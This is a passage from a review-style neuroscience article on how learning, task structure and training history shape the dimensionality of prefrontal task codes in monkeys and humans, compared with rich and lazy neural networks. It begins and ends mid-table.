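| Experiment | Variable | Role in the task | Change in decoding (one-sided tests) |
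|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour | matters only with shape | fell (P = 0.029) |
| 1 | Shape | matters only with colour | fell (P < 0.001) |
| 1 | Width | irrelevant | fell (P = 0.032) |
| 1 | XOR of colour and shape | predicts the reward | no significant change (P = 0.813) |
| 2 | Old or new colours | irrelevant | fell (P < 0.001) |
| 2 | Combination of colour set and context | irrelevant | fell (P = 0.023) |
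| 2 | Context | determines which shape brings a reward | no significant change (P = 0.383) |

In the first experiment, colour, shape and width again made eight conditions and 35 groupings, and the mean accuracy over all 35 also fell. The share of the variance along the first principal component rose from 47 to 58 per cent. The loss of width would be expected from an adaptive code, and rich learning would produce the same loss in a network.

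The researchers then used regression to measure each neuron's selectivity for colour, shape and XOR. They compared the spread of these selectivities across neurons with two models. In the random model, all three selectivities are drawn independently from the same bell curve. In the minimal model, only the selectivity for XOR can differ from zero. At stage 1, the neurons were statistically indistinguishable from the random model. By stage 4, they had moved significantly away from it and towards the minimal model.

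In this experiment, though, XOR was identical to expected reward, so neurons that came to signal little except an upcoming reward would have produced the same results, whether or not they represented the rule.

### New colours, the same rule

The second experiment dealt with this problem by adding pink and khaki. One new colour had the same reward for each shape as blue, and the other matched green, so the old and new colours shared two contexts. The researchers analysed the period when only the colour had appeared and the monkeys couldn't yet know whether a reward would follow. At that point the context mattered, but whether the colour was old or new did not.

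For each neuron, they measured how strongly it distinguished the two contexts with the old colours and with the new ones. The correlation between these two measures across neurons was −0.15 at stage 1, not significantly different from zero, and 0.37 at stage 4. A decoder trained on trials with the old colours also became better at identifying the context on trials with the new ones, and vice versa, while ordinary decoding of context didn't change. So the neurons carried information about context from the start, and learning made the way they encoded it more similar across the two sets of colours.

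The same correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.48 for shape. The XOR code carried over to the new colours from the first stage, perhaps because both sets used the same shapes. The monkeys also began to look away from unrewarded trials sooner than in the first experiment, which suggests that they reused what they knew.

This time, the neurons first mainly distinguished new colours from old ones (stage 1), which Wójcik and colleagues interpret as an effect of novelty. Selectivity then looked random at stage 2 and moved towards the minimal model at stages 3 and 4. The fading novelty of the new colours could explain part of the fall in decoding of the colour set, but it doesn't easily explain the later change from random to minimal selectivity.

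### A cost on activity

Wójcik and colleagues propose that neurons lose unused selectivity because firing costs energy. They showed mathematically that the minimal model gives the best XOR decoding for a given amount of activity. They then trained feedforward networks of 400 units to predict the reward while minimising

$$L = H(p, z) + \frac{\lambda}{2n}\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2.$$

The first term measures the error between the true reward probabilities $p$ and the predicted ones $z$. The second penalizes the firing rates $\mathbf{r}$ of the $n$ units, with strength $\lambda$. The networks had minimal selectivity when trained with $\lambda = 20$ and randomly mixed selectivity when trained with $\lambda = 0$.

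This happens because the penalty pulls each unit's selectivity for colour, shape and XOR towards zero. Only XOR selectivity remains, because only it helps to predict the reward. Without the penalty, each unit keeps the random colour and shape selectivity it had before training, just as lazy networks keep their initial mixture.

These networks received XOR as a ready-made input alongside colour and shape, so they show why a circuit might keep the useful signal and drop the others, but not how it computes XOR. The researchers acknowledge that noise or different initial weights, and not only energy, could lead to similar selectivity.

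They suggest that the prefrontal cortex may learn in two phases. At first, it could use its existing random mixture without needing to change its connections immediately. Over weeks, it could then refine those connections for the task. In network training, this would be called lazy learning followed by rich learning.

### Does learning reconcile the results?

The four studies differ in more than the monkeys' experience. They also mean different things by "high" and "low".

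| Study | Experience when recorded | Rules | Dimensionality | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigotti and colleagues | trained | two versions of a memory task | near-maximal | the number of conditions |
| Bernardi and colleagues | fully proficient | two opposite sets of rules | high, partly abstract | a simulated code without nonlinear mixing |
| Brincat and colleagues | trained | one for colour, one for motion | low | visual areas |
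| Wójcik and colleagues | from the first session | one | high, then lower | the same area earlier in learning |

A prefrontal code can have fewer dimensions than the code in visual cortex and still have nearly as many as its task variables allow. Brincat and colleagues' result therefore contradicts the others less directly than the labels "low-dimensional" and "high-dimensional" suggest.

The stage of learning can't be the whole explanation, because Bernardi and colleagues began recording only once their monkeys were fully proficient. Wójcik and colleagues accept this and suggest that the number of rules also matters. A monkey that knows a single XOR rule can reduce it to four memorised pairs, while one that has to switch between conflicting tasks may need a high-dimensional code to keep them apart.

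This fits the results from Rigotti's and Bernardi's monkeys, but Brincat and colleagues' monkeys also switched between two rules. Badre and colleagues noted that it wasn't clear how Brincat's task differed from similar tasks with high-dimensional codes. Tafazoli and colleagues trained monkeys to switch among three tasks and found that the prefrontal cortex reused subspaces where the tasks overlapped, so it may not need a separate set of dimensions for each task.

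The kind of context may matter more than the number of rules. Nogueira, Esteki and colleagues, in *The geometry of context-dependent biased decisions during learning*, recorded from the lateral prefrontal cortex while monkeys judged the direction of a stimulus, with rewards that favoured leftward choices at some times and rightward choices at others. Changing the context moved the population's activity mainly along the axis that already represented the evidence, so the same linear readout became biased towards one side. Learning made this shift faster. Such a shift is enough when the context only biases a decision, but when the context reverses the correct response, as it did for Bernardi and colleagues' monkeys, a linear readout needs a nonlinear combination of context and stimulus.

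Training history is another possible cause. Wójcik and colleagues' monkeys were given the whole task in their first session, and width was never relevant. Many other laboratories teach a task in parts or alternate blocks in which different features matter, which may lead neurons to keep encoding currently irrelevant information. Some evidence from the parietal cortex supports this. In *Low-dimensional encoding of decisions in parietal cortex reflects long-term training history*, activity strongly separated the categories in monkeys trained only to categorise directions of motion. In a monkey that had first learned to discriminate the directions, activity still reflected the individual directions after category training, though it was stretched along the axis that separated the categories.

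Nobody has varied both the number of rules and the order of training in one experiment. Researchers could teach monkeys one XOR rule until the code became low-dimensional, then add a conflicting rule for the same stimuli. If conflict between rules keeps dimensionality high, the dimensionality should then rise again and stay high.

The evidence for the fall itself also has limits. The monkeys made no choices, so the code might have been different if they had needed to prepare a response. Wójcik and colleagues partly addressed this by reanalysing recordings from four other monkeys that reported whether two shapes matched, which is also an XOR rule. In that task, both answers could earn a reward, and selectivity again moved towards the minimal model. But these monkeys were viewing passively in the recordings from before learning and doing the task in the later ones, so the change could reflect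 engagement as well as learning.

The researchers also recorded different neurons in each session. They moved the electrodes forward by at least 62.5 micrometres each time, or at least 1.5 millimetres over a monkey's 25 sessions, so recordings from later stages of learning tended to come from deeper sites. The second experiment makes depth a less likely explanation, because selectivity looked random again at stage 2 of learning the new colours, even though the electrodes had moved further still. The analysis also pooled the two monkeys, which could hide differences between them.

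Imaging the same cortex throughout learning avoids the problem of moving electrodes. *Coordinated multi-level adaptations across neocortical areas during task learning* did this in mice and found that dimensionality fell in the primary somatosensory cortex and one parietal area but not in another parietal area. A fall in dimensionality is therefore not unique to the prefrontal cortex, and it doesn't happen in every brain area involved in a task.

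## How many dimensions does the human prefrontal cortex use for a task?

Nobody can yet count the dimensions of a human prefrontal task code the way Rigotti and colleagues did in monkeys. In the most detailed attempt, researchers scanned the same people on two tasks. Prefrontal activity preserved many of the differences between stimuli when people had memorised arbitrary groupings of them, but little besides what the rule required when they followed a rule. However, the signals were so weak that the decoders were right only 50 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

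### What a voxel hides

In fMRI, the opposing preferences of the many neurons in a voxel can almost cancel out. Suppose each neuron in a voxel randomly fires either one more or one fewer spike per second under the "towards" rule than under "away". With 100,000 neurons, the average difference would typically be about 0.003 spikes per second. If 52 per cent of the neurons preferred "towards", it would be 0.04, about 13 times as large. fMRI therefore mostly detects variables for which neurons with similar preferences cluster together, and prefrontal neurons don't cluster much in this way.

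Each fMRI voxel averages over many neurons, which probably makes codes look lower-dimensional than they are. Neurons that respond to one combination of rule and stimulus add dimensions, but their responses are averaged away if they sit among neurons that prefer other combinations. Successful decoding is more informative than a failure to decode. If a linear decoder can separate two groups of conditions using voxel responses, a linear readout of the underlying neurons can separate them too, because averaging is linear. This holds at least as long as the blood signal is proportional to firing.

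Researchers can use repetition suppression to detect coding that a voxel's average hides. Many neurons respond less when the same thing happens twice in a row. If half the neurons in a voxel prefer "towards" and half prefer "away", the voxel's average is the same under both rules, but it should be lower when the rule repeats than when it changes, because the same neurons respond again. Researchers can look for neurons that respond to combinations by checking whether the signal drops more when a whole combination repeats than the repeated parts would predict. However, people also respond faster to full repetitions, and the shorter effort can lower the signal too.

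Scanning each person many times reduces noise, though it can't undo the averaging. Collecting four times as many trials halves the random error. The extra trials have to come from the same person, because the fine pattern across voxels differs between people.

### Two tasks with different structures

Bhandari, Keglovits and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Task structure tailors the geometry of neural representations*. They began training 94 people, of whom 21 withdrew and 37 failed to reach the required accuracy. They invited the remaining 36 to the scanner, and 20 finished. Each did about 2,000 trials of each task over ten days, five days per task.

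On every trial, a participant saw two pictures and heard a word, then chose between two categories. For example, one picture might show a child's or an adult's face, the other an indoor or outdoor scene, and the word might be a low or high number. A shape on the screen stood for each category, and the shapes swapped sides at random, so the category didn't determine which key to press.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the two picture features and $c$ the sound, each +1 or −1. The correct categories in the two tasks are then

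$$y_{\text{flat}} = abc, \qquad y_{\text{hierarchical}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)\,a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)\,b.$$

In the flat task, changing any one feature changes the category, so all three always matter. Participants memorised which stimuli went together without being told this rule. In the hierarchical task, the sound determines which picture matters, and participants learned this explicitly. A linear readout of three separate feature codes can't solve either task, so both require nonlinear mixing somewhere in the brain.

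People needed 1,416 trials on average to learn the flat task and 409 to learn the hierarchical one. In the hierarchical task, a change of sound from one trial to the next slowed them more than a change of picture did. In the flat task, a change in any of the three features slowed them by a similar amount. They therefore seem to have used the hierarchical task's rule even after long practice.

Bhandari and colleagues used the two tasks to test the rival accounts of the prefrontal code. A general-purpose mixture, which they call task-agnostic, should look the same in both tasks. Many groupings of the stimuli should be about equally easy to read out, and the code should generalise poorly. A task-tailored code should differ between the tasks, and the variables each task needs should be the easiest to read out.

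### What the prefrontal cortex encoded

The main analysis pooled about 625 voxels from five patches of the left lateral prefrontal cortex. The table gives decoding accuracies in per cent. "Generalisation" is accuracy on combinations of features that the decoder hadn't seen in training.

| Variable | Flat: decoding | Flat: generalisation | Hierarchical: decoding | Hierarchical: generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
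| First picture | 51.9 | not above chance | 51.8 | not above chance |
| Second picture | 56.2 | 52.1 | 52.7 | not above chance |
| Sound | 53.1 | not above chance | 61.5 | 60.3 |
| Response category | 53.9 | 53.5 | 54.4 | 51.4 |

The prefrontal cortex encoded the sound abstractly only in the task where the sound set the context. In the flat task, a decoder for the response category performed almost as well on conditions it had not been trained on as on those it had, even though the category depends on all three features at once. These differences suggest that the prefrontal cortex tailors its code to the task.

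The stimuli also varied in ways that were irrelevant to the task, such as the hair length of the faces and whether the number was odd. The researchers tested all 35 ways of splitting the eight combinations of these features into two equal groups, and none was decodable in the left prefrontal cortex after correction for multiple tests. This is evidence against an extreme version of the task-agnostic account, in which the area mixes everything that reaches the senses, but not against a milder version in which it mixes only what people attend to.

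The primary auditory cortex served as a control. It encoded the irrelevant feature of the sounds about as strongly as the relevant one, and it didn't encode the pictures. But the relevant feature was easier to decode in the hierarchical task than in the flat one there too, so greater attention to the sound could partly explain why the prefrontal cortex encoded that feature so strongly.

### From decoding to dimensions

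Shattering dimensionality, the mean accuracy over all 35 groupings of the relevant features, was 52.8 per cent in the flat task and 52.6 per cent in the hierarchical one. These scores are not comparable with the 75 per cent that Bernardi and colleagues found in monkeys before the image appeared, because fMRI noise pushes every accuracy towards chance.

Bhandari and colleagues also counted the groupings that were decodable above chance, and found 27 of 35 in the flat task and 21 in the hierarchical one. These counts don't necessarily mean that the population uses many dimensions. With little noise, 31 of the 35 groupings would be decodable above chance from a population that encoded only the three separate features. The other four, which group by the products $ab$, $ac$, $bc$ and $abc$, are the only ones unrelated to any of the three features.

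The researchers addressed this problem by testing only groupings unrelated to the features and to the response category. That leaves three groupings in the flat task ($ab$, $ac$ and $bc$) and two in the hierarchical task ($ab$ and $abc$). Accuracy was significant in the flat task (51.5 per cent) but not in the hierarchical task (50.2 per cent), and the difference between the tasks was not significant (p = 0.08).

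The test leaves out the mixing that the tasks require. The formula for the hierarchical task expands to $\frac{1}{2}(a + b + ac - bc)$, so the task depends on the products $ac$ and $bc$, which the test excludes. The test found no evidence of mixing beyond this, but the code may still contain the mixing that people needed to respond.

A clearer difference appeared when the researchers divided the patterns into two clusters, by response category in the flat task and by context in the hierarchical one. In the flat task, each cluster contains four kinds of stimuli, which can be split into pairs in only three ways, one for each feature. All three features were decodable in both clusters, with accuracies of 52.9 to 54.5 per cent. The four patterns in each cluster may therefore form a tetrahedron, which has three dimensions, the most that four points can have. They could also lie in a plane, with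 one inside the triangle formed by the other three.

Even a tetrahedron wouldn't be enough to show nonlinear mixing, because neurons that each respond to a single feature would also produce one. But those neurons would encode each feature along the same axis in both clusters. The measured axes in the two clusters were 89.7 degrees apart on average, and only the decoder for the second picture worked across clusters, with 51 per cent accuracy. Noise also makes estimated axes look perpendicular, but the angles between clusters were larger than those within a cluster, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the result.

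If each cluster were a tetrahedron and all its axes were perpendicular to the other cluster's, the flat task would use one dimension between the clusters and three within each, for a total of seven, the maximum for eight conditions. The evidence is too weak for such an exact count, and Bhandari and colleagues describe the dimensionality as intermediate.

In the hierarchical task, only the relevant picture was decodable within each context, at 54.7 and 57.8 per cent. The irrelevant one was at 51.0 and 50.0 per cent, neither significantly above chance. The axes for the two contexts were again nearly perpendicular. An idealised version of this code needs only three dimensions:

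$$\left(c,\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)\,a,\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)\,b\right).$$

The correct category is the sum of the last two terms, so a linear readout can solve the task.

In monkeys, by contrast, Mante and colleagues found that the frontal eye field still encoded the irrelevant feature and used the same choice axis in both contexts. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that training explains the shared axis. Monkeys usually learn how to respond before they learn the categories, while the human participants heard the whole rule at once.

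They also propose that the prefrontal cortex starts with a high-dimensional code and compresses it wherever the task has structure that can be learned. The flat task has no such structure within each category, so the extra dimensions would remain. The proposal resembles what Wójcik and colleagues saw in monkeys, but the human study scanned people only after training, so it can't show that compression took place.

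### Objections and replies

The journal *eLife* published the study with three reviews and judged the evidence solid. One reviewer questioned whether the hypothesis could have failed, arguing that the flat task amounts to memorisation, so any system would represent it with more dimensions than a task with a useful rule. Bhandari and colleagues replied that a lazy learner would use a high-dimensional code for both tasks, so finding a difference was informative. They added that the flat task can be compressed, since an artificial network with only two hidden units can learn it.

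The reply shows that the result wasn't inevitable, but the flat task still isn't strong evidence that the code is tailored to the task, because a task-agnostic code would also contain the many distinctions within each category. The loss of information about the irrelevant picture in the hierarchical task is better evidence, as is the change in which variables were abstract.

Another reviewer pointed out that people made more errors in the flat task than in the other task (14 per cent against 8 per cent in the scanner). Bhandari and colleagues answered that they had analysed only correct trials and had controlled for response times. Using equal amounts of data from the two tasks didn't meaningfully change the results. They also agreed to stop treating non-significant differences as evidence of no difference.

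Reviewers also asked for a visual control region. Preliminary results from early visual cortex showed codes for relevant and irrelevant visual features. They also showed a code for the context in the hierarchical task, even though that context came from a sound. A later conference abstract, *The functional organization of task-tailored neural representations for control in human neocortex* (Keglovits, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025), reports that sensitivity to context in the hierarchical task was widespread across the brain, even in areas devoted to one sense. Some of the tailoring is therefore not specific to the prefrontal cortex, and it may not begin there.

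### Combined codes in EEG

Each fMRI pattern blends activity from the whole trial. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, can track a code from moment to moment but locates it only roughly. In 2020, Atsushi Kikumoto and Ulrich Mayr used EEG to look for conjunctive codes, which are patterns specific to one combination of rule, stimulus and response. Each rule mapped stimulus positions to response positions, so the same stimulus required different responses under different rules.

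At each moment, a decoder estimated the probability of every possible combination of rule, stimulus and response. If the EEG carried only a separate code for each, the decoder's wrong guesses would tend to share a rule, stimulus or response with the correct combination. A conjunctive code raises the probability of the correct combination only, and regression can separate this increase from the effects of the separate codes.

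The recordings contained both kinds of code. According to Badre, the strength of the conjunctive code was among the best predictors of how fast a person responded on a given trial, and other researchers have replicated the result. In the same recordings, strong conjunctions preceded larger switching costs, probably because features shared by the two trials reactivate the old combination, which then competes with the new one.

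People can prepare more than one combination. In *The role of conjunctive representations in prioritizing and selecting planned actions* (Kikumoto, Mayr and Badre, 2022), 24 participants prepared two actions, one of which was more likely to be needed, and a cue then indicated which to perform. They took 371 milliseconds on average for the likely action, with errors on 11 per cent of trials, and 428 milliseconds for the less likely one, with errors on 22 per cent. In most errors, participants performed the other prepared action rather than a random response.

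Conjunctive codes for both actions were present while people prepared, before the responses themselves could be reliably decoded. A stronger conjunction for the likely action went with faster and more accurate responses when the cue called for that action, but with slower responses and more errors when it called for the other one. Two plans can therefore still compete when they have separate patterns.

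A conjunctive code implies some nonlinear mixing, but its strength on a trial doesn't measure how many dimensions the code uses. In *A Transient High-dimensional Geometry Affords Stable Conjunctive Subspaces for Efficient Action Selection*, Kikumoto, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) examined dimensionality more directly, using a procedure that trades speed against accuracy to find when people could respond correctly. According to Badre's review, a strong conjunction formed within a stable, high-dimensional geometry just before people selected a correct response. If the geometry is high-dimensional only briefly, fMRI would mostly miss it. The EEG signal may also come from outside the prefrontal cortex.

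In *Practice reshapes the geometry and dynamics of task-tailored representations*, a later study by the same group, 40 people practised a task over three days, and stronger conjunctions predicted larger improvements in performance. The researchers had expected practice to separate only the combinations that people need to distinguish, which is a more selective change than a general rise in dimensionality.

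### Abstract states and goals

A code that treats different situations as the same can help people act in situations they haven't practised. *Neural representation of abstract task structure during generalization* (Vaidya, Jones and colleagues, 2021) is an fMRI study in which people imagined selling photographs in three goblin kingdoms. Each kingdom had its own tastes and contained three places, shown as landscapes. Participants weren't told which places were in the same kingdom, but could work it out from which kinds of photograph sold.

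Participants next learned the value of new kinds of photograph in one place per kingdom, then had to choose in the other six places without feedback. Those who were later scanned chose correctly on 96 per cent of first attempts. These first choices took about four seconds and later ones just over one second, which suggests that people worked out the answer when they needed it.

Places in the same kingdom evoked similar activity patterns in parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex of the 16 people scanned. Patterns in the fusiform gyri, which process visual images, differed between individual places instead. Vaidya and colleagues had expected to find patterns for the kingdoms in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and in the hippocampus. They found no evidence of these when they analyzed each region as a whole, but a finer search found some in the orbitofrontal cortex.

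A shared code for three kingdoms needs at most two dimensions. The result shows that the prefrontal cortex carried such a code, but the same voxels could also have carried many other distinctions. The method compared activity with expected patterns of similarity and didn't test every possible grouping.

Zhang and Yu (2024), in *The representation of abstract goals in working memory*, tested whether the brain encodes size and colour goals along separate axes. On each trial, participants had to remember one of four goals: make a coloured shape bigger and redder, bigger and greener, smaller and redder, or smaller and greener. They saw the shape they had to adjust only after a delay. If the brain uses separate axes for size and colour, the codes for the four goals should form a square.

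The goals formed a four-sided figure when plotted along the two directions in which EEG activity varied most between them. The figure's score is its area divided by its squared perimeter, which is 1/16 for a perfect square and less for a squashed one. The square appeared over frontal electrodes while people held the goal in mind, and over posterior electrodes only late in the second delay, when they were applying the goal to the shape. In an fMRI version of the experiment, the frontal code appeared in parts of the lateral, orbital and medial prefrontal cortex.

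Because the method keeps only two directions, it can't show that a third is unused. Four goals could form a tetrahedron that looks like a square from one side. A separate comparison tested a model in which all four goals are equally far apart, as in a regular tetrahedron. That model matched best over posterior electrodes early in the trial, and the match probably reflected the sight of the cue.

Zhang and Yu link a clearer goal square to better memory, mainly by comparing each person's more and less accurate trials. Among the 22 people in the EEG experiment, those with a clearer frontal square during the first delay also tended to make smaller errors, but the correlation fell just short of significance (p = 0.064).

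### Does high dimensionality improve performance?

Badre and colleagues predicted that high-dimensional codes help people switch tasks. The EEG studies support part of their reasoning, since strong conjunctions and a high-dimensional geometry accompany fast, correct responses. But the evidence so far goes against the prediction itself, because people switch tasks less well after strong conjunctions.

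Bhandari and colleagues tested which parts of the prefrontal code were related to behaviour. In the flat task, people were faster and more accurate when their prefrontal activity lay further from the boundary between response categories. How clearly the activity encoded individual features made no detectable difference. In the hierarchical task, a clearer code for the context went with faster responses, and a clearer code for the relevant picture went with more accurate choices. These results relate behaviour to a few useful axes rather than to the number of dimensions. One reviewer asked whether people make errors when relevant distinctions collapse, but Bhandari and colleagues didn't answer this in their provisional reply. The study couldn't measure switching between the two tasks, because people did them on different days.

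Evidence from learning is suggestive but less specific to cognitive control. Tang, Mattar and colleagues (2019), in *Effective learning is accompanied by high-dimensional and efficient representations of neural activity*, found that people who quickly learned the values of new objects had higher-dimensional activity across the whole brain. High dimensionality may help learning, or people who have learned more may have more distinctions to represent.

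Two tasks can also become easier to tell apart without the brain using more dimensions. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, people who trained on tasks with similar structures performed worse than people who trained on dissimilar ones. Magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity, showed correlated patterns for the similar tasks and anticorrelated patterns for the dissimilar ones. With practice, the patterns for the similar tasks shifted towards anticorrelation and the gap in performance narrowed. Perfectly anticorrelated patterns lie at opposite ends of a single axis, so separating two tasks this way requires only one dimension.

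## Do networks and brains match when the same analysis is run on both?

When researchers run the same analysis on networks and brains, activity in the frontal cortex usually looks more like that of a rich network, which has reshaped its representation to fit the task, than that of a lazy one. But two of the three main studies used only a single task with two rules. The third used 26 tasks, but its networks learned to imitate brain activity and didn't perform any of the tasks.

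### Trees in two gardens

In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues had 32 people play a gardening game. On each trial, a player saw a tree and decided whether to plant it. The trees varied in how many leaves and branches they had, with five levels of each. In one garden only the leaves determined whether a tree would grow, and in the other only the branches did. A coloured frame around the picture indicated the garden. The players had to learn from rewards and penalties which feature mattered in each garden, and their accuracy rose from 64 per cent before the main training to 88 per cent in the scanner.

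The networks learned a simplified version of the task, with a blurred spot in place of the tree. The spot's horizontal position determined the reward in one context, and its vertical position determined it in the other. Each network had 25 inputs for the image, two for the context, 100 hidden ReLU units without recurrent connections, and one output that predicted the reward. The researchers trained 30 networks at each of several initial weight scales, from 0.01 (rich) to 3 (lazy).

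They then considered three main ways to arrange the stimuli in state space. Let $x$ be the feature that matters in context A and $y$ the feature that matters in context B:

| Geometry | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | $(x, y)$ | $(x, y)$ |
| Orthogonal | $(x, 0)$ | $(0, y)$ |
| Parallel | $(x, 0)$ | $(y, 0)$ |

A further axis can separate the two contexts. The grid keeps both features in both contexts. The orthogonal geometry drops the irrelevant feature and gives each relevant one its own axis, while the parallel geometry puts both relevant features on one axis, which represents how good it would be to plant the tree. These geometries predict different distances between trees. If $x$ and $y$ run from −2 to 2, the best tree in one garden and the best tree in the other are about 2.8 apart in the orthogonal geometry, whereas only the context axis separates them in the parallel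 geometry.

The researchers fitted the distances each geometry predicted to the networks' hidden activity and to the fMRI patterns. The orthogonal geometry fitted the rich networks best, and the grid fitted the lazy ones best. In people, the orthogonal geometry fitted best in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the posterior parietal cortex and the mid-cingulate cortex. None of the six other geometries explained the prefrontal patterns significantly. Early visual cortex mainly followed the density of the branches in both gardens, so the prefrontal cortex wasn't simply passing on a visual code.

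This result counts against a task-agnostic code in the prefrontal cortex, which would have looked more like the grid. But the comparison between network and brain is indirect, because a match means that the same one of seven idealised geometries fitted both best. An untested geometry might fit either better.

The evidence is stronger for which features the brain kept than for how many dimensions it used. Explaining 95 per cent of the variance in hidden activity took six principal components in rich networks and nine in lazy networks. In people, it took nine in early visual cortex, 15 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 19 in each of the other two regions. By this count, the regions that resembled rich networks had the most dimensions. When the researchers removed components and repeated the fit, two were enough to detect the orthogonal geometry, and keeping more than six brought no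 benefit. The remaining components could be noise or carry other information. The idealised grid and the orthogonal geometry both need only three axes, so finding that one fits better reveals little about dimensionality.

People whose brain activity fitted the orthogonal geometry better tended to make choices that followed the two correct category boundaries more closely. The rank correlations were 0.38 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, 0.36 in the mid-cingulate cortex and 0.27 in the parietal cortex.

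The study found no evidence for the parallel geometry, but this may depend on the task and the layer. The buttons for "plant" and "don't plant" swapped sides at random, so a common decision axis was little help in preparing a movement. In networks with two hidden layers, the orthogonal geometry dominated the first layer, but the researchers could induce a more parallel one in the second. Deeper networks trained on the tree pictures themselves under rich learning had a grid geometry in their early layers, an orthogonal one in the middle and a parallel one near the output. A rich network can therefore match any of the three geometries at some depth, and the comparison does not determine which layer corresponds to the prefrontal cortex.

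The match does not imply that the brain starts learning with weak connections, because networks that started with large weights also reached the rich solution when training penalised large weights. The researchers treat the initial weights as a way to produce different geometries rather than as a model of synapses. The training schedules also differed, since the networks practised both contexts in random order, while people did their main training in one context at a time.

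### The same geometries in the frontal eye field

Flesch, Juechems and colleagues then fitted the geometries to Mante and colleagues' recordings from the frontal eye field of two monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots. The match with the networks was clear in only one monkey, where the orthogonal geometry fitted best. In the other, a model with colour alone fitted best, because the recorded neurons hardly responded to motion even when the monkey had to judge it.

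Mante and colleagues had found that the neurons kept information about the irrelevant feature. Timing explains most of this difference, because the new analysis used activity from 300 to 600 milliseconds after the dots appeared, and earlier activity looked more like the grid. To account for the change, the researchers added recurrence to their model. Its units accumulate evidence about both features, but more slowly for the irrelevant one, and the context input then gradually suppresses it. A recording can therefore look rich or lazy depending on which part of the trial researchers analyse.

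The study also compared single units. In the rich networks, the two context inputs tended to have opposite effects on a hidden unit, so a unit active in one context was silent in the other. Up to about 60 per cent of hidden units responded in only one context. Silencing them reduced accuracy to about 70 per cent, while silencing units that responded in both contexts made no difference. In the monkey with the orthogonal geometry, about 65 per cent of the significantly responsive neurons were selective for colour in the colour task or for motion in the motion task, with a strong bias towards colour.

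That seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that the neurons' fractional task variance (FTV) had one broad hump near 0, since both groups analysed recordings from the same experiment. The difference between their measures may explain the conflict. A neuron whose task variances are 0.03 and 0.02 has an FTV of only 0.2, but a significance threshold between those two values would classify it as specific to one task. Sharing an experiment also means that the two analyses aren't independent evidence about how the cortex codes tasks.

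### Twenty-six tasks across the cortex

The widest comparison comes from Ito and Murray (2022), in *Multitask representations in the human cortex transform along a sensory-to-motor hierarchy*. They used public fMRI recordings of 24 people who each did 26 tasks, including arithmetic, visual search, the Stroop task and imagining movements. Some tasks had several versions, for a total of 45 conditions. Eleven of the tasks, such as watching films, required no response.

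For each of 360 cortical regions, Ito and Murray made a table of the similarity between the conditions' activity patterns, always comparing patterns from different imaging sessions. They computed the participation ratio, a graded count of dimensions, from the table's eigenvalues. The ratio was high in sensory regions, lower in the association cortex (which includes most of the prefrontal cortex) and higher again in motor regions. When they sorted the regions into ten groups along this gradient, dimensionality fell over the first three groups (p < 0.001) and rose, much less clearly, over the rest (p = 0.038).

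On this evidence, association regions respond to many tasks with similar patterns. In networks trained to recognise images, dimensionality usually has the opposite profile, rising in the early layers and falling in the later ones.

Weak signals in the association cortex could produce part of the dip, however. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between conditions $i$ and $j$ and the table is symmetric, the participation ratio equals

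$$\frac{\left(\sum_i s_{ii}\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}^2}.$$

The diagonal entries $s_{ii}$ measure how well each condition's pattern repeats from one session to another. If all 45 patterns are completely distinct, the true dimensionality is 45. With random errors of about 0.1 in the off-diagonal entries, the measured dimensionality is about 16 when the diagonal entries are 0.5, and about 4 when a weaker signal reduces them to 0.2. Ito and Murray found that dimensionality correlated at 0.94 with how accurately a decoder could identify the 45 conditions, and they took this as a sign that both measures were reliable. But noise could also produce this correlation, because it would lower both measures.

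Noise might also explain why the two fMRI studies disagree about raw dimensionality. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues counted more components in the prefrontal cortex than in visual cortex, while Ito and Murray found fewer dimensions in association regions than in sensory ones. Noise adds components to a simple count but can lower a measure based on how well patterns repeat. The tasks also differed. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues varied trees within a single game, while Ito and Murray compared activities as different as arithmetic and watching a film.

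### Networks that turn visual activity into motor activity

To reproduce the dip, Ito and Murray trained networks with ten hidden layers of 500 units each. The input was the activity of 81 points in a visual region during one of the 45 conditions, and the correct output was the activity of 276 points in a motor region during the same condition. The networks therefore learned to convert visual activity into motor activity, without receiving the task's stimuli or rules or producing its responses.

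Rich networks reproduced the profile, with dimensionality falling in the early hidden layers and rising towards the output. Their hidden activity first stopped resembling the visual region and then began to resemble the motor region. Lazy networks kept the visual pattern through all the hidden layers and converted it only at the readout. So not every network trained between the same two regions shows the dip in dimensionality.

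Ito and Murray also compared the similarity tables of the layers with those of the brain regions. The average cosine similarity was 0.42 for rich networks and 0.37 for lazy ones, a difference that was small but highly significant across repeated training runs. When the researchers matched the ten layers to the ten groups of regions, lazy networks fitted better in the first two groups, which consist mainly of visual areas, and rich networks fitted better in the other eight.

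The design limits what the match can show about task representations. The brain data supply both the network's inputs and its outputs, so only the hidden layers are a real test. The networks were also linear, and a linear layer can't add a dimension that its input lacks. Dimensionality rose in the later layers because activity became more evenly spread over existing axes. A linear network also can't produce the nonlinear mixed selectivity that a task like the dot task requires. Ito and Murray suggest trying recurrent networks next. They also point out that the 26 tasks weren't built from a systematic set of shared components, so the data can't show whether the brain reuses components in new tasks.

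### Two monkeys with different geometries

Fascianelli and colleagues found a different geometry in each of two monkeys that performed the same task equally well. The studies above treat the cortex as having one geometry for a task, which a network either matches or doesn't.

On each trial, a monkey looked at a target on the left or the right. A cue signalled whether to stay with the target from the previous trial or shift to the other one. Two cues meant "stay" (a vertical grey rectangle and a yellow square) and two meant "shift" (a horizontal grey rectangle and a purple square). The previous response, the rule and the shape of the cue together make eight conditions. The correct response depends on the combination of previous response and rule, much as it depends on dot position and rule in the dot task.

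The researchers analysed 205 neurons from the first monkey's dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 188 from the second's, using activity from 200 to 500 milliseconds after the cue appeared. They measured decoding and cross-condition generalisation for all 35 balanced groupings.

| | Monkey 1 | Monkey 2 |
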